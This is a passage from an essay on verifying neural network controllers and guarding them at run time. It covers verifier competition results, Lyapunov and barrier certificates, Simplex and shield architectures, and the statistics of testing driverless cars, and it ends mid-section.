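A network that can be verified quickly may still be unsafe. The tools found a counterexample in 47 of the 186 checks, about a quarter. The most studied networks in this field therefore violate some of the properties researchers wrote for them, although a single wrong advisory doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

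### What current verifiers can and cannot settle

The latest competition took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first among thirteen tools, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Its introduction still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 checks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those checks allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 125 of 200 checks on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. The transformer checks excluded the easy cases, and transformers contain operations that linear bounds capture less well than ReLUs. Controllers often have few inputs, which makes verification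 easier. ACAS Xu has five, compared with thousands for a small colour image.

Verifiers are also complicated programs, and some contain errors. One test in a 2025 verification competition had 50 cases, each with a hidden counterexample, so any "safe" verdict was wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the 50 cases as safe, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had proposed the test. To discourage wrong verdicts, the competition deducts 150 points for each one and awards 10 for a correct one.

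Rounding causes a different kind of error. A proof usually treats the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them. In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for 2026 but acknowledge that verdicts very close to a boundary can still depend on how the computer does arithmetic.

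### Proofs about the closed loop

The results so far concern single decisions. Marzari and colleagues consider the tools for verifying single decisions the most mature, and say scale is the main limit on proofs about whole closed-loop runs. To prove a property of a whole run, a verifier starts with a set of states and bounds the network's output over that set. It then uses a model of the environment to compute a set containing every possible next state, and repeats. Each round slightly overestimates which states are possible, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. Controllers with memory are even harder to verify, because the verifier must also account for every internal state that past observations could have produced.

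A separate competition tests such proofs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows five of the systems and the time three of the tools needed for a proof.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
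| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | no proof | not reported | no proof |

All of the controllers in the 12 benchmarks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The docking controller looks correct in simulation, but CORA's computed set of reachable states grows too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, which caps the spacecraft's speed at a limit that rises with its distance from the craft it is docking with. The rule is nonlinear in the state variables because speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of squares.

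Some successful proofs also cover fewer cases than they appear to. CORA proved that a CartPole controller settles the cart in the middle of the track, but only after shrinking the starting range of each of four variables to 40 percent of its original width. The proof therefore covers 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 percent, of the intended starting states by volume.

One benchmark is a closed-loop version of vertical collision avoidance. An aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below. Each second, one of nine small networks, selected according to the previous advisory, produces a new advisory for the pilot. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder in each of the next ten seconds. Two tools tested four rates of descent, first assuming that the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations and then that the pilot always picks the worst. They proved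 three of the eight cases safe and found violations in the other five, each in less than half a second. These results are useful, but they cover only a 4-foot range of starting altitudes and two fixed ways of responding to an advisory.

Progress here is slower than for single decisions. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach cut its time on one pendulum benchmark from 40 minutes to 14, but the list of problems the tools could solve hardly changed.

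### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Reachability proofs like these cover a few seconds of operation. A certificate can cover all future time.

A Lyapunov certificate is a function V that gives every state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step (V(s(t+1)) < V(s(t))). For example, if a controller halves an error x at each step and V(x) = x², then V falls to a quarter of its value each step and the error shrinks towards zero. For a real controller, engineers choose a limit c and prove that V falls from every state where V is at most c, except the target. A run that starts in this set cannot leave it, because leaving would require V to rise, and it must approach the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system approaches the target, and the states with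 V at most c are a certified part of it.

Engineers use similar reasoning to prove safety with a barrier certificate. This is a function that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and they prove that no step can change its value from zero or negative to positive.

Both kinds of certificate turn a question about an endless run into a question about one step. If engineers combine the controller, a model of the environment and the certificate into a single network, an ordinary verifier can answer the one-step question. The 2025 competition included two sets of such problems. One set involved a drone moving in a vertical plane, and its combined network had six inputs and 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 conditions and refuted the other 12, and no other tool scored any points. Those proofs apply to a small network that approximates the drone's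 physics, rather than to the physical equations.

The other set contained safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 checks. Six certificates were valid and six were not, which shows why learned certificates need their own proof. Marzari and colleagues write that these methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

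Current work trains the controller and certificate together. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this for systems with known nonlinear dynamics. It then checks the result by mixed-integer programming, using a binary variable for whether each neuron is on or off, and expands the certified region step by step. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a network keeps an iron ball levitating at a chosen height. The solver dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions over a region of states, and a classical stability calculation covered the states immediately around the target.

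Like other exact checks, these methods scale poorly. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact verification is difficult for large state spaces and deeper networks. It instead uses faster, looser bounds and trains the controller together with a contraction metric. This metric is a measure of distance under which any two runs of the system move closer together.

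### Training a network to be verifiable, and what it costs

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Set-based training passes a set of nearby states through the network at each update, instead of a single state, and adjusts the weights to suit the whole set. The robot in the table above had a second controller of the same size, trained this way. CORA's proof time fell from 412 seconds for the first controller to 2.3 for the second, and CROWN-Reach's fell from 135 to 22. JuliaReach, which could not verify the first controller, verified the second in 7.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 640 pieces for the first controller but only 25 for the second.

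This is the best evidence that verifiability depends on training as well as on the type of model. The two controllers have the same architecture, so a rule based on model families would treat them identically.

Such training penalizes loose bounds as well as bad behaviour. In the lane example, the interval bound on y was 2 although y never exceeded 1. Penalizing this bound would shrink the weights even though the network was already doing what the engineer wanted. Across many neurons, this makes the network less able to fit its task.

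The vision transformers in the 2025 competition give some idea of the loss in accuracy. Their developers kept them shallow and narrow and trained them to resist small changes to the image, in one case with an added penalty on interval bounds. The two models classified 60 and 62 percent of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs on which ordinary networks exceed 95 percent. Part of that gap comes from the models' small size rather than their training. Even with these design and training choices, the best verifier failed on more than a third of the selected checks.

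Published comparisons of controllers tend to report how much faster the proof becomes, but not how much return is lost. Sasaki and colleagues give no returns for the two robot controllers, so the verifiability tax of set-based training on that task is unknown. Both controllers met the requirement to avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, which suggests the loss was tolerable there.

Relying on a certificate can also restrict a controller's use. The iron-ball controller seems to work from more states than its certificate covers, but an operator who relied on the proof would have to stay inside the smaller certified region.

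### The reply from those who favour restriction

Supporters of restriction can point out that a network must be small or specially trained before anyone can verify it. Engineers who build such networks give up some design freedom to get a proof, as they would if they were restricted to verifiable model families.

They can also argue that an engineer can estimate in advance how long it will take to check a tree from its number of leaves and variables. For networks, CORA's proof time differed by a factor of about 180 between two controllers of the same size, and a developer may learn only after training that no proof is possible. The check for a tree is also simple enough for another engineer to audit, whereas a network verifier is a large program that may be wrong, as the 30 false "safe" verdicts in 2025 show. Kaulen and colleagues' longer-term goal, which would partly address this, is for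 verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

A tree's list of leaves shows every region where the tree breaks a rule. An and colleagues used this to find and correct 88 faulty leaves in their climate controller. For networks, finding every such region is harder than finding one counterexample. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of a vertical collision-avoidance network. An approximate method covered 90.8 percent of them in 12.8 seconds, but an engineer who wants to remove every fault also needs the remaining 9.2 percent.

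Repairing a network is also riskier, because one weight can affect the output for many states. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly. In one run, a language model edited a network to match a set of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4 percent, but the network no longer met a fuel-reserve requirement. After another edit, guided by the verifier's result, the network met the requirement again.

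These are good reasons to prefer a tree when it performs as well as a network and the property concerns single decisions. They are weaker for closed-loop properties, because much of the difficulty there comes from the model of the environment, which is the same for a tree.

### When a small network is itself a verifiable family

Neural networks can meet the definition of a verifiable family. ReLU networks with five inputs and 300 neurons meet it for single-decision properties like those of ACAS Xu, since several tools settle all the standard checks within two minutes. For closed-loop properties, the size limit is lower and depends on the system. Networks with one or two hundred neurons qualify in some systems with up to 12 state variables, especially after set-based training, but the docking controller with 512 neurons does not.

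Small networks can reproduce the rules of a decision tree. Gross shows that when inputs are whole numbers, two neurons can compute any threshold test exactly. If the braking controller described earlier measured speed in whole metres per second, its test "speed above 20" could be written as max(0, v − 20) − max(0, v − 21), which is 1 from 21 m/s upwards and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons would compute the distance test, so a network with four hidden neurons would make the same decisions as the tree.

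When the environment has a manageable number of states, the type of model may not matter for verification. Gross used a model checker that queries the policy for its action in each reachable state, then computes the probability that the whole system meets a requirement. The checker does not analyze the policy's internal structure, and its computation depends mainly on the number of reachable states. In all 18 runs on three small tasks, the first network that the language models wrote already achieved the best probability possible for any policy, so requiring verification did not reduce performance on that measure. For tasks like these, ease of proof is no reason to allow decision trees but forbid neural networks.

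## The case for guarding an unrestricted controller at run time

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and apply their proof to a smaller component that overrides it before it causes harm. On this view, only the overriding component has to be verifiable, so the learned controller can be a network of any size, and its developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

The F-16 fighter already carries a run-time guard called Auto GCAS. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, installed less than two years earlier, predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft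 less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers did not have to prove anything about the pilot, and the same design could guard a neural network.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a primary controller is designed for performance, a simpler backup controller keeps the system safe, and a decision module chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds its run-time safeguards on Simplex and treats them as especially useful while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

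The decision module must act before a violation occurs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit now, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system in recoverable states forever.

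The module accepts the primary controller's action only if the next state will still be recoverable, and otherwise it uses the backup controller. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it therefore stays in one at every step, however the primary controller chooses its actions. This argument requires a correct set of recoverable states and a reliable prediction of the next state.

Engineers can compute the recoverable set in advance, or the module can simulate the backup at every step and check that it reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that such run-time checks can replace advance verification of the backup. If a new backup plan fails its check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s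 controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### A worked example: when to start braking

A vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle has a simple backup, which is to brake until it stops. Let v be its speed, b its braking deceleration and t its reaction time, the delay between the decision to brake and the brakes taking hold. During the delay the vehicle travels v × t. It then takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so travels another v²/(2b). The module must hand over to the backup while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

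D = v·t + v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², D is 10 + 25 = 35 m. The braking tree described earlier would crash at this speed, but with this monitor the backup would start braking at 35 m and stop the vehicle in time. The monitor would protect a neural network equally well.

A monitor that checks only at intervals needs a larger margin. If it checks every 0.1 s and the primary controller can accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the monitor must hand over at about 38 m.

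Uncertainty about braking matters more. Suppose the braking deceleration b is 8 m/s² on a dry road but could be as low as 4 m/s² on a wet one, and the monitor cannot detect which value applies. It must then use 4 m/s² everywhere.

| Speed | Switching distance if b = 8 m/s² | Switching distance if b may be 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.3 m | 17.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 35.0 m | 60.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 71.3 m | 127.5 m |

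On a dry road at 20 m/s, the cautious monitor intervenes 25 m earlier than necessary. If the vehicle's sensors have a range of only 35 m, the monitor must also limit the vehicle to 14.9 m/s, about a quarter slower. If the designer instead assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the road allows only 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that starts its stop 35 m from an obstacle hits it at about 14 m/s.

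### Shields

Simplex hands control to a separate backup controller, whereas a shield removes only the unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. They translate the rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the system still obeys the rule. The model may leave out detail, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do. An algorithm then treats control as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards.

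One of their example rules is that the water in a tank must never fall below 1 litre. Suppose users draw up to 2 litres per step and an open valve adds 2 litres. At 3 litres or more, the controller may open or close the valve, because the level cannot fall below 1 litre in one step. Below 3 litres, a closed valve could break the rule, so the shield requires the valve to be open. An engineer can check these two cases by hand, no matter which model chooses among the permitted actions.

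A shield can also allow a small, fixed risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in a grid world with slippery floors and pools of lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The shielded agents broke the safety rule only a few times, while an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

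### Control barrier functions

When actions are continuous, such as a braking force, a filter can adjust the action instead of rejecting it. Engineers define a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. This is like the barrier certificates described earlier with the sign reversed, but here it helps to choose actions while the system is running. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under action u, and the primary controller proposes u_des, the filter solves this problem at every step:

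minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

This constraint is called the barrier condition. Its left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all, so the system cannot leave the safe set. If each state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. The constraint is linear in u, so standard solvers can find the closest safe action quickly.

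For the vehicle, if we ignore reaction time, h is the distance to the obstacle minus v²/(2b). The barrier condition limits the acceleration u to at most b(αh/v − 1). At 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the filter allows gentle acceleration of 2 m/s² at a distance of 50 m and no acceleration at 45 m. It requires braking at 4 m/s² at 35 m and full braking at 25 m. A Simplex module could wait until 25 m and then brake as hard as possible, so the filter's smoother response means driving somewhat slower. A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply.

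### Updating the verified part during training

A fixed backup may be so cautious that it prevents the learned controller from finding better behaviour. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with REVEL, which alternates between a neural policy f and a verifiable symbolic policy g. The symbolic policy divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula in each. A verifier supplies a set of states, φ, which g provably never leaves, even in the worst case that a model of the environment allows. The combined policy takes the network's action f(s) if every state that could follow it lies in φ, and otherwise takes g(s).

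Training starts from a hand-built g and repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate g and combine the two.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning while g guards it.
3. Fit a new g to the combined policy, accepting only versions that the verifier can prove safe, and compute a new φ.

REVEL never has to verify the network. Anderson and colleagues report that the best verification methods of the time failed to verify any network from their benchmarks within half an hour.

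Experiments on ten control tasks compared REVEL with two learning algorithms that lack worst-case guarantees. Each of the two broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten tasks. One of them, although designed for safe exploration, averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum task. REVEL performed about as well as the other algorithm, or better, on seven tasks. It also outperformed a version of itself with a fixed shield on four tasks, two of them by a large margin. In adaptive cruise control, the fixed shield made the car slow down early, while REVEL learned to close the gap faster without crashing.

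The main drawback was computation time. On eight of the tasks, constructing shields took an average of 87 percent of REVEL's training time, and on one it took 7.7 hours. REVEL's guarantee also depends on worst-case models that Anderson and colleagues built by hand for each task.

REVEL still relies on a verifiable model family, but only for the backup. The combined policy could even satisfy the strong rule, which requires a safety proof before deployment, although nobody has proved anything about the network inside it.

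### What intervention costs

In principle, a guard need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only when that action could lead to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and makes every unsafe policy safe, so the best return achievable with it equals the best return of any safe policy. A policy that takes risks might still earn more, but that difference is due to the safety requirement rather than the filter.

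The experiments used a simulated car in two tasks. One filter simulated the backup at each step and accepted an action only if the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in any of the five training runs per task, and the final return matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered controller. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of which states were safe. It also preserved the return but allowed some violations.

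In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) measured how often a shield has to act when friction, mass and other physical properties change between episodes. Their shield estimates the current dynamics from recent motion, which could reduce the need for a permanent worst-case margin like the one in the braking example. It was triggered in 7 to 29 percent of steps, depending on the task. A trigger means the robot was close enough to a hazard to need a full safety check, so the shield may have changed a smaller share of actions. Episodes took 5 to 45 percent longer to compute. Violations were less frequent than with the comparison methods, but the formal guarantee is weak. Even if a safe action is always available, it permits violations in an average of 2 percent of steps at the chosen setting.

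*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural filter to keep the body of a 29-joint humanoid robot away from a protected region. In a walking task, the robot kept 97 percent of its unfiltered return and reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent. This is a good trade for a complex machine, but Zhang and colleagues state that the filter's safety estimate is not a formal certificate. The car's filter could offer a stronger guarantee, probably in part because a car can always fall back on stopping, whereas a walking robot that freezes may fall over.

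Simplex can also slow a system down. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a decision module kept a learned path-following controller within the required 0.9 m of its path. On one path the controller rarely if ever needed the backup, and the average speed hardly changed. On a square path the backup had to take over, which lowered the average speed.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term for the extra conversation and computation needed when a checker reviews the actions of tool-using language models. Adding the checker multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. The verifiability tax instead measures lost return.

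### Verifying the monitor

Critics object that run-time protection only moves the verification problem to the monitor, the backup and the model of the dynamics. Hobbs and colleagues reply that the monitor is usually easier to verify because it ignores the controller's performance goals. The monitor's proof doesn't become harder when the primary controller grows, and engineers needn't repeat it when they update that controller. Their argument is convincing for the braking vehicle, where the monitor evaluates one short formula.

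The case for guarding an unrestricted controller at run time is less convincing for systems with many state variables. Oh and colleagues note that the standard method for computing the largest safe set does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their simulated car had more than 40 observations. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete tasks. For larger systems, engineers can simulate a backup at run time, accept a small safe set that causes many interventions, or train a neural filter, which needs its own proof.

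The monitor also depends on its sensors. Hobbs and colleagues warn that faulty navigation data could make Auto GCAS roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground, so the aircraft needs separate checks for such faults. For perception, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours pairing different algorithms or sensors, because identical backup components can fail together, especially when they contain learned models.

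### Systems that cannot stop

An aeroplane in flight cannot brake to a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues suggest other safe conditions that a backup can maintain indefinitely, such as circling in clear airspace or, for a spacecraft, following an orbit that never comes too close to its target. These backups work only if the system can reach the safe condition in time. They may also conflict with other safety rules. An aircraft close to both the ground and the edge of a no-fly zone might have to enter the zone to avoid a crash.

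In some states, no action is safe. For example, a strong push can leave a humanoid robot unable to both keep its balance and stay clear of a person. Standard barrier filters then have no solution, because no action satisfies the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained their filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm, and the robot learned to fall away from the person. That response is sensible, but it cannot support a claim that the system is always safe. Proofs about the primary controller have the same limit, because no controller can recover from such a state.

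### Harm from the interventions themselves

If a monitor returns control to the primary controller as soon as a danger has passed, that controller may immediately cause the danger again. The system then switches back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make a vehicle uncomfortable to ride in. Keeping the backup in control for longer prevents chattering but reduces performance. The path-following robot's dwell time of 12.45 seconds kept it in backup mode for an extended period.

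Hobbs and colleagues recommend barrier functions as a remedy for chattering because these functions change the action smoothly. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a drawback of safety filters and prefers Simplex for systems with limited computing power. The disagreement may come from implementation, since a filter that is smooth in theory still acts at discrete intervals on a real computer. Training the primary controller with the filter also helps, because the controller can learn to avoid actions that trigger an override.

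False alarms can make a run-time guard useless, because users may switch it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to decide when the system should intervene. An intervention counted as justified only if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could recover.

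### Dependence on the monitor

A guarded controller needs its monitor for as long as it operates. Oh and colleagues' result applies only if the policy runs with the same filter it had in training. A policy trained this way may never have learned to avoid a wall, because the filter always prevented the collision. Engineers must also keep the monitor's model accurate as brakes wear and loads change. A verified decision tree needs no separate monitor, although any closed-loop proof about it also becomes outdated when the vehicle changes.

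Some monitors also have to be inactive at times. Auto GCAS must not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly say that run-time protection is a way to increase confidence in safety but does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. If a neural network were flying the aircraft, engineers would need separate evidence that it could land safely without the monitor.

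## The case for accepting black boxes on tested performance

Much of the evidence that a controller is safe without a monitor comes from testing, and some philosophers and researchers think good test results can be enough. On this view, controllers should be judged by how often they harm people, so a black box that does less harm than the alternatives is the better choice, even if nobody can explain it or prove anything about it.

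### Accuracy before explanation

The philosophical argument comes mostly from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London replied to critics who would give up some diagnostic accuracy for models that doctors can understand. He pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments nobody can fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, and only clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful measurement of results matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up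 for the added risk to patients.

London would limit even a black box that scores well to the tasks on which researchers have validated it. He would also look for the conditions in which its accuracy breaks down, compare it with standard care in prospective trials and keep auditing it in use.

London's argument applies better to some controllers than to others. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand materials and loads well enough to justify a design from a mathematical model. Braking is closer to structural engineering, so a proof based on a model of a vehicle's brakes deserves considerable weight. Pedestrians and other drivers are much harder to model, so a closed-loop proof that involves them is less reliable and the case for measuring results is stronger.

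In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a black box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to another end, such as showing that a decision is justified or does not discriminate. They should then ask for that end directly, because there may be other ways to achieve it. For a controller, the end is usually to avoid injuring people, and test results and proofs are both evidence that it does. Krishnan's argument therefore counts against requiring that people understand a controller, but not against requiring that a computer check it.

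*Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* reprints, in Spanish, a February 2020 tweet by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 percent success rate and a human surgeon with an 80 percent success rate. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. At those rates, banning it would mean about 100 more failed operations among 1,000 patients.

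Rudin and colleagues replied that the robot need not be opaque. The Spanish article raises a different difficulty, that the choice depends on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is. The surgeon with better average results could still be the worse choice for an unusual patient.

### When a restriction causes more harm

The moral argument behind these examples is that if regulators forbid a black box and the permitted controller injures more people, those additional injuries count as much as the ones the restriction prevents. Rudin thinks this conflict seldom arises with structured data, but where it does, the right choice depends on how many injuries each option would cause.

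Suppose a black-box controller fails in 1 of every 10,000 uses, while a verified controller is proven never to brake too late for a stationary obstacle but fails in other ways in 2 of every 10,000 uses. If all failures are equally harmful, the black box is safer because it fails half as often.

The result can change if the failure that the proof rules out does more harm than the others. Suppose it accounts for 20 of the black box's 100 failures and is s times as harmful as any other. The black box's total harm is then 80 + 20s, compared with 200 for the verified controller, so the verified controller does less harm if s is greater than 6. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

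| Black-box failures of the excluded type, out of 100 | How many times worse this type must be to favour the verified controller |
|---|---|
| 100 | more than 2 |
| 50 | more than 3 |
| 20 | more than 6 |
| 5 | more than 21 |
| 1 | more than 101 |

A proof could justify accepting a higher overall failure rate if it rules out deadly crashes, but not if it rules out only a rare and minor fault.

The comparison also assumes that engineers know both failure rates. If they tested each controller 10,000 times and saw one failure from the black box and two from the verified controller, the difference could easily be due to chance. They would need about 235,000 tests of each controller to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5 percent significance level.

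Finally, the example allows only two choices. Engineers might be able to keep the black box from braking late by adding a run-time guard, without accepting the verified controller's other failures.

### How much testing can establish

A simple rule shows how much a perfect test record is worth. Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for large n gives

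p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. To support the black box's rate of 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. To support the failure rate of the CartPole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starting states, they would need 25 million trials, also without a failure.

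Road deaths are so rare that test driving can't easily show that a driverless car is safe. In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that a driverless car would need to cover 275 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the calculation uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumes no failures during the test. The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

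In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles. They found that some demonstrations of reliability would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Aviation's usual target is even stricter, at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need more than 340 years to log that many hours. Butler and Finelli concluded in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level.

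Butler and Finelli also questioned the shortcut of running several separately written programs together. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams can make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that their failures are independent at such low rates would itself take far too much testing.

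Supporters of performance testing can reply that these targets concern very rare events. Less severe car crashes are common enough to measure with a large fleet.

### Waymo's crash record

The best current evidence for judging a learned system by its results comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By its own analysis, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58.

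The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

The 82 percent figure partly depends on an adjustment for human crashes that aren't reported to the police. Waymo estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82 percent, with no adjustment.

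An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and gave similar results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of such crashes was 4 percent higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. A rule that accepts black boxes on performance would have to require companies to publish it.

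Waymo's record shows that a driving system that relies on machine learning can injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. This considerably strengthens the moral argument. Current tools are far from proving a closed-loop safety property for a whole car in city traffic. If regulators had required such a proof and people had driven the same miles instead, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes.

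However, the record doesn't show that any family of models is safer than another. Waymo's analysis doesn't identify the kind of model that chooses the car's actions, and crash rates reflect the whole system, including its sensors and the remote staff who can advise it in unusual situations. The analysis also compares the cars with human drivers rather than with the same cars running a verified controller, which might have done better or worse.

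Waymo says it has not driven enough to obtain a statistically significant result for fatal crashes alone. Its mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies during the test.

### New conditions

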